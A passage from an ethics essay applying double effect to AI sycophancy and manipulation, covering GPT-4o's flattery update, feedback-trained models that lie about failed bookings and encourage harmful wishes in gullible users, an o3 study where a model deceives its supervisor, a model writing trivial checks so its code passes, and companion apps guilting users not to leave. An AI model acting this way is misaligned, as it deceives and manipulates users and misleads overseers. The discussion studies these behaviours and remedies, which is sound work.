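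Nobody knows who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts. Some of the participants were presumably in the right, and flattery may have made their judgement more accurate. But the flattering chatbot was set up to approve of whatever they had done, so its approval was no evidence that they had acted well. Any confidence they took from it was unjustified, which is a bad effect on the user. The other person in the dispute may also miss out on an apology.

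### A means that nobody chose

OpenAI seems to have met the intention condition. It wanted satisfied users, and its own rules discouraged flattery. In a fixed-outcome test, where users would become overconfident with or without the update, it would still have had a reason to release it. In its first account, OpenAI used the language of double effect, warning that attempts to make a model supportive can have "unintended side effects". Its quick withdrawal of the update is further evidence that it did not want the flattery.

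The means condition is harder to satisfy. When a model calls a poor business plan brilliant, the user may rate the reply highly because they falsely believe the plan is good. If they had seen through the praise, they might not have given a thumbs-up, leaving training nothing to reinforce. On this account, the false belief is a means to the rating, although nobody planned it.

This argument has a gap. The user may press the button simply because praise is pleasant, whether or not they believe it. In that case, the false belief is also a side effect of the training. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues cannot settle this, because they show that flattery makes people more certain and raises their ratings, but not that the certainty causes the higher ratings.

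In an earlier experiment, the good rating plainly depended on the user's false belief. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another model. In one set of conversations, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking software always returned an error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. They could not see the software, so they gave good ratings when the assistant told them the booking had succeeded. The model began as an ordinary, safety-trained assistant, but within a few rounds of training it was lying about bookings. A user who knew the booking had failed would have had no reason to be pleased.

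Some orchids look and smell like female bees, and males pollinate them while trying to mate. The orchid reproduces because the bee is fooled, though no one intended to fool it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in their human evaluators to seem better without improving.

The four conditions govern agents, so a training process does not seem able to violate them, but a developer can, because it chooses what the process rewards. If a developer knows that some of the approval it rewards comes from false beliefs and carries on, it is using those beliefs as a means. A developer that does not know is closer to Aquinas's man who causes a death by accident and is guilty only if he failed to take due care. In April 2025 OpenAI was somewhere between the two. It knew that sycophancy was a risk and had not measured it, so it most clearly failed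 the minimisation requirement.

It is also unclear what the good effect was supposed to be. A thumbs-up does not itself benefit the user. OpenAI collected ratings as a sign that an answer had been useful, and calling a bad plan brilliant does not make an answer more useful. If the good effect is the user's pleasure, and that pleasure depends on believing the praise, flattery produces it through a bad effect. If the good effect is useful advice, flattery contributes nothing to it, so the reply fails the proportionality condition because no benefit offsets the harm. High praise for poor work also fails the act condition, whatever the user does with it.

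### Reserving the worst replies for susceptible users

OpenAI's update affected users in general, but Williams and colleagues found that training on ratings can also produce a model that behaves well with nearly everyone and badly with a few. They simulated therapy-like conversations in which some users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, while others preferred sound advice. The background notes on the first group suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while advising the others properly. The result held when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible.

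A developer that looks at averages could easily miss this. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. A developer weighing proportionality therefore needs to know how the harm is distributed, because a small average effect can include serious harm to the people least able to resist it.

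In a human adviser, picking out the gullible would be strong evidence of intent. Williams and colleagues looked for such evidence by having a model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and sometimes included a plan to deceive the user for the user's own supposed good. Training had directly rewarded only the replies, but the justifications changed to fit them. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning in people. They decline to conclude that the model intended to manipulate anyone, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Even taken at face value, the reasoning would do little to justify the advice under double effect, because the model would be using deception as a means to a good end, which the means condition forbids.

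The obvious fixes worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety examples made little difference, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking at all by commenting on the weather at their destination. Other researchers have tried to remove the reward a model gets for changing the user.

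These experiments are now old and used simulated users. Williams and colleagues admit that some of the users' behaviour was unrealistic, particularly in conversations where users gave better ratings after acting on harmful advice. Their case depends on the weaker assumption that a few real users reward replies that are bad for them. The GPT-4o update has since made that assumption easy to believe.

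### Whether the model was trying to please

A model can learn to flatter in at least two ways. Training may give it a habit of agreeing, without any representation of what the habit is for. Or it may learn that someone is scoring its replies, and flatter because it predicts that flattery will score well. Only the second kind of model has anything like an aim, but both kinds give the same answers as long as flattery scores well.

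*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for telling such models apart. The paper, a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores its output. A model can earn high scores without being reward-seeking, because it need not have a concept of a score.

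To measure this, the researchers take two copies of a model and train each on a large collection of invented articles, memos and textbooks. For one copy, the documents describe a world in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies cannot simply imitate behavior they have read about. Any difference in how the two copies then act shows how far the model follows the grader. Like the fixed-outcome test, this method changes one thing and observes how the system responds, but it varies what the model believes about its reward rather than whether an outcome will happen. Training the belief into the model, rather than stating it in the instructions, also makes the model less likely to suspect a test.

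The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training, before any safety training. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its work. Højmark and colleagues report that a late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. In one transcript that the researchers chose as an example, the model wrote that it was about to deceive the supervisor and then did so.

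This is good evidence that training can produce something close to an aim of pleasing the grader. But it comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and it does not show that GPT-4o flattered people for the same reason. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might think about its grader when writing code but, in ordinary conversation, rely on habits of satisfying the user. In a discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* on the forum LessWrong, a reply on the team's behalf suggested using the method to study sycophancy, which the team had not yet explored.

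Such a study could teach one copy of a model that graders reward candour while users want praise, and teach another copy that graders reward praise while users want candour. If the second copy flattered more, the model would be flattering to raise its score. It would then intend to win the user over as a means to that score, even if its developer did not. If both copies flattered equally, habit would be the better explanation, and the intention condition would hardly apply to the model.

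The difference affects how well OpenAI's promised tests can detect sycophancy. A model that flatters from habit will probably also flatter during a test, but a reward-seeking model that recognises the test may be candid until it ends.

### Influence that ignores reasons

OpenAI did not want the flattery, the training process cannot have intentions, and the model's aims are uncertain. An account of manipulation that does not require a bad intention would therefore fit this case better.

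Philosophers have usually defined manipulation by what the manipulator is trying to do. On Robert Noggle's influential account, a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that the manipulator thinks should govern them. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, argues that this approach misses many ordinary cases. One of his examples is a politician who gives voters excellent arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about it. The politician uses arguments only because these voters respond to them, and would use anything else that worked better. The voters reason well, yet Klenk thinks the politician manipulates them.

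In Klenk's view, people who persuade honestly choose their method because it helps others see what reasons they have, and would choose a different method if it did not. The politician is a manipulator because this motive is missing. Manipulators choose whatever works, and even when that is a good argument rather than flattery or guilt, they do not choose it because it reveals reasons. They rarely want their targets to reason badly, and Klenk calls the damage to the target's reasoning a mere side effect. If he is right, a great deal of manipulation would satisfy the intention condition.

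Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, extends the account to systems that may have no intentions by looking at their function. A video recommender's function is to keep people watching. It selects videos without regard to whether they give the viewer any good reason to watch, so Klenk counts it as manipulative regardless of what its designers intended.

A thumbs-up signal is indifferent to reasons in this sense. It adds the same amount to the score whether the user is pleased by sound advice or by a compliment. But it was only one of several signals in OpenAI's training, and others depended on whether the answer was correct. The whole system was therefore not completely indifferent to reasons, but the update seems to have made it more indifferent by weakening the signal that had limited flattery. Klenk treats manipulation as something a person either does or does not do, which is hard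 to apply to a system trained on a mixture of signals.

Klenk's idea fits best with double effect's act condition. If influencing people without regard to their reasons is a bad kind of act, a flattering reply is wrong whatever its purpose. But this might condemn too much. Klenk concedes that his view might classify too many generative AI systems as manipulative, and in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) he warns that an overly broad definition would burden designers with unnecessary requirements. A chatbot should not have to present an argument when it says something kind to a grieving user. Klenk also allows that manipulation is sometimes harmless, for example between lovers, and that an appeal to emotion can reveal reasons.

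A narrower rule would cover the GPT-4o case. When someone asks an assistant to judge their work, plan or conduct, its verdict should depend on the merits of what it is judging. An outsider can check this by submitting a good business plan and a bad one. If the assistant calls both brilliant, its praise does not depend on their quality.

### What the user would have heard instead

Even so, a flattering chatbot may not leave people worse off. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, points out that any claim of harm depends on a comparison, and that the comparisons in the study by Cheng and colleagues are unusual. The models flattered users more than humans did, but those humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. The critical chatbot in one experiment was told to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people with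 a marital quarrel would otherwise have consulted anyone like that. They would have talked to a friend, who might well have taken their side, or brooded alone.

Tappin gives the example of an experiment in which people who talked to GPT-3 for 15 minutes became less lonely, by about the same amount as people who talked to a stranger online. People who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts did not become less lonely. The chatbot therefore looks helpful compared with YouTube but no better than a stranger, and the study did not compare it with time spent among friends.

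This is a sound objection to the claim that sycophantic chatbots have made people less willing to apologise. Nobody has good evidence yet about what conversations with chatbots replace, and Tappin acknowledges that such evidence will be hard to collect. The objection also matters for the proportionality condition, because a harm counts less against an act if it would have happened anyway. For example, a user loses little when ChatGPT says "you did nothing wrong" if the user's sister would have said the same.

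It does not excuse the developer, however, because under the minimisation requirement, the developer's conduct is compared with what else the developer could have done. A doctor who prescribes a needlessly harmful dose is not excused because the patient would otherwise have taken something worse from a neighbour. The developer chooses between a more flattering model and a less flattering one, so what the user's friends would have said is irrelevant.

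Tappin's point still matters for measuring the harm in that comparison. A sensible developer would replace flattery with balanced replies, which probably make people less contrite than condemnation does. The gaps that Cheng and colleagues measured therefore probably overstate what a developer could achieve by removing flattery. Their study had no neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

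That finding suggests that an assistant cannot avoid flattering people by withholding judgement alone. It may have to say what the user seems to have got wrong, or at least mention how the other person in the dispute might see things, which it can do without condemning anyone. The flattering replies in the experiments were much less likely to mention that perspective. OpenAI had a simpler option in April 2025, because it still had the earlier, more balanced version of GPT-4o and could restore it in about a day.

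## Training objectives that give no credit for changing the user

OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's flattery by going back to an earlier model. A developer could instead adjust the training signal so that a model gets no reward from changing what its user believes or wants. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe a general way to do this, which they tested on a toy problem and a simulated recommender system. They do not mention double effect, but they want an agent that will not use certain parts of the world as a means to an end, which is very close to the means condition.

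### Incentives to control the user

The method relies on instrumental control incentives, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Agent Incentives*. An agent has this incentive over a variable if it can affect its own score through that variable. To check, suppose the agent could choose its effect on the variable separately from all its other effects. If that choice would change the score, the incentive exists.

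One example is a system that recommends posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect what the user clicks on. It may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so the system can get more clicks by recommending posts that stir up strong emotions.

Ward and colleagues proved that a control incentive requires the same kind of path in a causal diagram as intention does. But the incentive depends on what the best possible policy could gain or lose through the variable rather than on a particular agent's reasons, so a developer can look for it before training.

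Everitt and colleagues also suggest a remedy for the recommender. The developer trains a separate model to predict what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions, and rewards the system for those predicted clicks. The system then gets no reward for changing the user's opinions. However, if the developer trains the predictor on people whose opinions have already shifted, the reward will include the effect of that shift.

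### Scoring a reply as if the user had not changed

Farquhar and colleagues generalise this remedy. They call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to say what its value should be and if deliberately trying to change it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. To reward a system for producing the right political beliefs, someone would have to write down which ones are right, and that might itself be unethical. Removing the reward for changing those beliefs avoids the problem.

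The developer first chooses the variable to protect, then picks a default action and estimates what the variable would have been if the agent had taken it. Finally, the developer scores each possible action as if the variable had kept that default value. Compare the two scores:

$$\text{ordinary: }\;\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{a},a}(\epsilon)\qquad\qquad\text{path-specific: }\;\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},a}(\epsilon)$$

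Here $a$ is the action, such as a reply, and $\bar a$ is the default action. $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward, $\pi$ is the policy the agent will follow afterwards, and $\epsilon$ stands for everything left to chance. $\mathbf{Z}$ is the protected variable, with $\mathbf{Z}_a$ its value after the action and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ its value after the default. The formulas differ only in that bar. (The full definition also subtracts the reward for the default action, but this is the same for every $a$ and does not affect which one scores best.)

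In the paper's toy problem, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. For the path-specific agent, the designers fix the person's position as "on the path" when they calculate the score, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

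### A simulated recommender

The larger experiment used a simulation that other researchers had built, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A population of recommender systems learned to predict what users would click on. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often, and all users grew more interested in whatever the systems showed them. Every ten steps, the best-scoring systems replaced the worst. This selection favoured systems whose users had become more predictable.

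Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but not their loyalty, because they assumed that earning loyalty through good service is acceptable. They scored the systems as if preferences had followed a default course. Across 100 runs, preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary scoring. The recommendations were about as accurate, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

Removing the incentive did not stop users' preferences from drifting as a side effect. Even a system that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users came to like whatever they saw. Accurate systems caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics.

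Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes a system safe only if the protected variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions. The experiments with deliberately slanted autocomplete give some reason to doubt this.

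### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a user asks an assistant to judge a business plan and then rates the reply. The rating depends on the reply's quality and on how it affects the user's self-regard. The developer protects self-regard, using its level after a neutral reply as the default. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Reply | Quality | Rating gained through self-regard | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
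|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Flattering, with better advice | 0.8 | +0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Harsh | 0.75 | −0.3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

If the model can choose only between the candid reply and the plain flattering one, the flattering reply scores higher under ordinary training, 0.9 against 0.7. It scores higher only because of its effect on the user's self-regard. The path-specific objective gives no credit for that effect, so the flattering reply's score falls to 0.5, below the candid reply's 0.7.

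Now suppose the flattering reply also contains better advice than the candid one, raising its quality to 0.8. It scores higher under both objectives, and the user still comes away with an inflated opinion of themselves. The method has worked as designed, since the inflated opinion no longer adds to the model's reward. Under double effect, that opinion is now a side effect, and the reply meets the means condition.

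The advice may still fail the proportionality condition. It is better by 0.1, but the path-specific score doesn't measure whether that improvement is worth the harm to the user's judgement. That harm could matter a great deal if, for example, the user is about to invest their savings. Farquhar and colleagues raise a similar worry about recommenders, that the content that most interests someone with a given outlook might also radicalise them.

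The method also does not enforce the minimisation requirement. Under path-specific training, the model would still score 0.8 if it gave the same good advice without the compliments. This improves on ordinary training, which would score the version with compliments higher, but it gives the model no reason to leave them out.

Ordinary training would reject the harsh reply because hurt users give low ratings. The path-specific objective ignores the hurt, so the harsh reply scores 0.75 and the candid one 0.7. An objective that gives no credit for improving users' self-regard also gives no penalty for damaging it. This can be useful when fair criticism stings, since the model doesn't lose points for making it, but it also removes one incentive for kindness.

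### Penalising the shift

A developer could instead penalise changes in the user directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried something like this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They list a few "safe" preference shifts and penalise a system for departing from them, rather than trying to define a bad shift. In one safe shift, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In another, they change as they would if the user saw random recommendations, which roughly stands in for having no recommender.

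In their simulation, a system trained only for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards one spot, where users were more predictable. With the penalty, preferences stayed closer to the safe ones, and engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The combined score, which adds engagement to two measures of safety, rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalised system was trained to raise that total, so the rise is weak evidence of success. More encouragingly, the penalty worked almost as well when the system trained on a learned model of the users, with no direct access to how their preferences changed. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers had set up the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement.

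The penalty measures how much less the user would have valued the chosen items under the safe preferences, although its name suggests that it measures the size of a shift. In practice, the training objective adds up the value of each item to the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have been with random recommendations.

In the business plan example, if both safe versions of the user have the default self-regard, this objective gives the plain flattering reply 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.9, less than the candid reply's 2.1. But the flattering reply with better advice gets 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.8, again more than the candid reply. Like the path-specific objective, this one allows a reply that changes the user if that reply would have been the better choice anyway.

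The developer could instead penalise the change itself. Subtracting 0.2 from the path-specific score of any reply that inflated the user's self-regard would reduce the flattering reply with better advice to 0.6, below the candid reply. With a penalty of 0.05, the flattering reply would still score higher. The developer has to decide how much false confidence to accept for better advice, which is the judgement the proportionality condition requires. Even a very small penalty would favour the same advice without the compliments, so it would also help with the minimisation requirement.

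But a penalty on all change would also penalise honest replies. If the user already thinks the plan is brilliant, a candid reply would change their mind and a flattering one would not, so the penalty would favour flattery. Carroll and colleagues recognise a version of this problem and say they do not want a system that actively tries to keep preferences fixed. To avoid it, the developer has to penalise only bad changes, which means specifying which changes are bad.

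### Choosing the default

Both methods need an estimate of what the user would have been like otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to get one. The most principled is to choose a trusted policy and simulate what would have happened under it. If that is too hard, the designer can use a rule for how the user's state normally changes, or hold that state at its starting value. In all three cases, the estimate must not depend on the action being scored, or the incentive to change the user returns.

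None of these is straightforward to apply to an assistant. Freezing the user's opinion at the start of the conversation works badly for the overconfident user, because someone who still believes the plan is brilliant would then be rating a candid reply. The trusted policy could be an earlier model, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored, but that version might have flattered the user too. The default could also be whatever the user would have done without a chatbot, but nobody has good evidence about that, as Tappin's objection showed.

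*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) argues that the difficulty would remain even without missing data. It compares eight objectives for systems that can change what people want, assuming for the sake of argument that the designer knows exactly how people's preferences would change. Every objective either leaves some incentive for undesirable influence or is so restrictive that doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy.

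Judging a system by its users' initial preferences can lock users into those preferences. If a therapy chatbot learns what a user values while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Using the preferences people would have developed without the system avoids some of this. Carroll and colleagues put both the path-specific method and their own earlier penalty in this group. But this approach gives the system no credit for helping people improve on what they would have become alone.

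An objective based on a user's default preferences can still push people in a bad direction. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. If his assistant persuaded him to become one, he would hate the life. Left alone, he would have kept his ambition, so the objective rewards the assistant for making him a poet and keeping him at it. His later misery doesn't count, for the same reason that hurt feelings did not count against the harsh reply.

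One of the eight objectives would allow the system to influence a person only if every version of that person, before and after, preferred this to having no system. This protects Derek, but it rarely allows the system to do much. In another example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to see them if he became a believer. Inaction is the only policy that satisfies both versions of Bob.

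These results count against any attempt to find one best objective. Double effect only has to determine whether an act is permissible, so several different objectives could pass. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count. But the proportionality condition still depends on whose preferences count, because weighing the harm to Derek requires deciding whether the would-be poet or the unhappy one is the better judge of his life.

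### When changing the user is the point

A tutor that gets no reward for changing what its pupil believes has no reason to teach. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) found the same loss of incentive in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, which tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In one game, a weak player can bluff an opponent by acting strong. When the researchers removed the reward for influencing the opponent, the player stopped bluffing.

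In the other game, one player knows a number and sends a report to a second player, who bets on the number. The informed player usually gains when the bet is right, but sometimes gains more from a particular wrong bet. Here the path-specific objective prevented deception by preventing learning altogether. The informed player could score only by influencing the bet, so once the objective stopped counting that influence, every report scored the same.

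Double effect does not have this problem, because ordinary learning is not a bad effect. The path-specific objective, however, treats every change in the protected variable alike. A developer can partly avoid this by protecting a narrower variable. For a mathematics tutor, the developer could reward changes in what pupils know about fractions while protecting their opinion of the tutor. Carroll and colleagues point out that influencing the user may be the main purpose of educational assistants and therapy chatbots, so it is important to choose the protected variable well.

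Sahbane and colleagues had more success with "shielding", in which a program checks each new policy for deception during training and rejects the deceptive ones. Under their definition, a speaker deceives only if it intends to influence the listener's decision while the listener holds a false belief that the speaker does not share. Honest reports pass the check, and the informed player learned to report the number truthfully. But the program had to examine every possible situation, which is feasible in a game with a few outcomes but impossible in conversation. It also had to start from a policy already known to be safe.

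For matters of fact, a developer can measure how far the user's beliefs end up from the truth and ignore how much they changed. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes such a measure, called belief misalignment. It compares the listener's beliefs with the facts, one feature at a time, so it can detect misleading statements that each do little harm but add up over a long conversation. A tutor would score well on this measure by teaching, while a flatterer would score badly. The measure doesn't help with political values or Derek's ambitions, because there is no agreed truth to compare them with. Those are the cases that path-specific objectives suit best.

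### Trying it on language models

To apply the path-specific formula to a chatbot, a developer has to know how a reply changes the user's beliefs and how those beliefs change the rating. The invented example listed these effects separately, but a real user gives a single rating that combines them. No user can both read the flattering reply and keep the self-regard they would have had without it. Farquhar and colleagues note that when effects unfold over more than one step, experiments alone cannot identify the quantity their method needs. A simulation can supply it, but the accuracy of the result then depends on how well the simulation models the user.

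Current models are mediocre at predicting how a conversation will change a user's beliefs. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) collected 1,035 conversations between people and AI systems and tested whether language models could predict how far each person's beliefs would shift. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was about 0.3 to 0.5, so the predictions accounted for at most a quarter of the variation, and they were systematically miscalibrated. The presence of manipulative tactics in the text did not track how much people's beliefs changed, so looking for such tactics was no substitute for predicting the shifts.

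A developer could avoid modelling beliefs by having a separate model score the replies, much as Everitt and colleagues suggest for clicks. Developers already do something similar with preference models, which learn from human judgements to predict which replies people would prefer. Flattery cannot improve a preference model's mood, but it may have improved the moods of the people whose judgements the model learned from. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a preference model by having it pick the best of several generated replies to each request. It sometimes picked replies that could disempower the user, for example by deciding a question of values for a user who had asked the assistant to do so. The tendency was weaker than raw user feedback would suggest, but the paper concludes that standard training may not reliably reduce such replies, and recommends explicitly rewarding empowerment.

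A related method, MONA, removes a different incentive. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model credit for everything that follows from an action, including rewards many steps later. MONA gives credit only for the immediate result, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In one test by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote checks for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write checks so simple that almost any program would pass. It did not learn to do this with MONA, and its programs did better on checks that people had written.

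In a long conversation, MONA should remove the assistant's reward for winning a user over in its first message to get a better rating for its tenth. This holds only if the overseer judges each message without waiting to see how the user reacts, since the MONA paper reports that the problem can return when approval depends on outcomes. The paper acknowledges that MONA also doesn't address a single flattering reply that earns a good rating straight away. The thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update rewarded replies of that kind.

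Even a perfect objective would not determine what the trained model pursues, as the CoinRun example showed. The MONA paper warns that a model may, for example, adopt strategies because they fit a character the developer gave it. An assistant could learn to flatter from the human writing it was first trained on and keep the habit through a later stage that gives no credit for flattery. The developer's choice of objective would meet the means condition, but the developer would still need to test the finished model's replies.

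## Companion apps that keep users from leaving

A path-specific objective gives a model no reward for changing what its user wants, but the makers of companion apps have a financial reason to reward such changes. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.ai, offers conversation with a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or an invented character. Its maker earns money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, and usually earns more the longer people stay. The possible harm is mainly to users' desires. A user who had decided to leave may come to want to stay, or may gradually develop a dependence on the app that they would prefer not to have.

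### What the apps replied to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching conversation records for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". These expressions appeared in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of two other collections. In the longest conversations the figure passed 50 per cent. An app can therefore treat a goodbye as a sign that a user is about to leave, and the most engaged users are the most likely to say one.

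The researchers then tested six of the most downloaded companion apps, collecting 200 replies from each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion, and sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the replies. PolyBuzz tried to hold the user back in 59 per cent of cases, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.ai in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5, or 374 of the 1,000 replies from these five apps. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The goodbyes came from a program after short conversations, though the paper calls them "real farewells", so the figures may not hold for someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

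To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral farewell or one of five replies based on the apps' own. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, attributed to an invented app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table gives averages.

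| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
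| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?", then a complaint about getting no answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

(Some of the apps' replies used more than one tactic, and a few simply ignored the goodbye, which the experiments did not test.)

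All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral farewell did. Even the most effective added only about 80 seconds, which is little time for one person, but these apps have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom say goodbye every day. The experiment may overstate the effect on real users, because participants said goodbye on the researchers' instructions and may have had no pressing reason to leave. It may also understate the effect, because they had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes and had little attachment to her. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

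In that further experiment, people who received the fear-of-missing-out reply were more curious than those who received the neutral one, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing, so enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages, often to protest, but not why they stayed longer. Guilt explained neither, perhaps because it takes a longer relationship to develop. These explanations rest partly on correlations between what people reported feeling and what they did.

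The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43 per cent of participants replied politely, including one who told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too".

### Attachment outside the laboratory

*Artificial Intimacy* (2026), from Britain's communications regulator Ofcom, treats AI companions as an online safety issue. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports Ofcom survey figures showing that about 9 per cent of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 have used one for company or someone to talk to. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 in the UK had interacted with an AI companion, and that about half of those were regular users. The surveys covered different age groups and probably counted different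 things as companionship.

Neither figure measures dependence, and the evidence for it is more anecdotal. When Character.AI suffered outages, Britain's AI Security Institute found many posts on a Reddit forum describing anxiety and other symptoms of withdrawal. De Freitas and colleagues mention that Replika users reported something like grief after the company removed its erotic role-play feature. Both findings suggest that some people become strongly attached, but a forum attracts the keenest users, so its posts cannot be used to estimate how common such attachment is.

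Users can become attached to a companion without being mistaken about what it is. Only one in four young people in Autonomy's survey trusted their companion "completely" or "quite a bit". *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) argues that people engage with chatbots as they do with characters in novels, through make-believe. One example is a woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She said she did not believe he was real, but that his effects on her life were. If this argument is right, correcting a user's beliefs would do little to weaken the attachment.

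Their account also complicates the act condition. "I need you" is a false statement if a company's software presents it as fact, but may be no more a lie than a line in a play if the user understands it as fiction. Character.AI displays a notice that everything its characters say is made up. Yet in *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips (2026) recorded how characters on the service answered the question "Are you human?", and one replied, "Yes, I am". Someone who asks that sincerely has stepped outside the story and is owed a true answer. A user who says goodbye has usually stepped outside the story too. They really do have to cook dinner or go to bed, and a reply that treats their departure as a scene to prolong can delay that.

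### What the longer session depends on

To apply the means condition, suppose a company says the good effect is a longer conversation. The fear-of-missing-out reply seems to prolong the conversation by making the user curious. Without that curiosity, most people would have left, as most did after the neutral farewell. So the user's curiosity is a means to the longer conversation.

But a feeling can be a means without being a harm. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers, and few people think readers need protection from the suspense. The means condition applies most clearly to replies that work by making users angry, by making them feel guilty in a long relationship, or by appealing to a lonely person's longing to be needed, because these feelings are unpleasant in themselves or make the person worse at deciding what to do.

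A different objection applies to the curiosity hook, because the extra time is itself the harm when a user has decided to leave and does not enjoy staying. The company wants that time because it brings in revenue, so the hook fails the intention condition. It also does badly on proportionality, since the company benefits while the user loses part of an evening. The wrong is small, as a company might point out, because users are free to leave and a minute is not much to lose, but the company still intends them to stay for that minute, so it is not a side effect.

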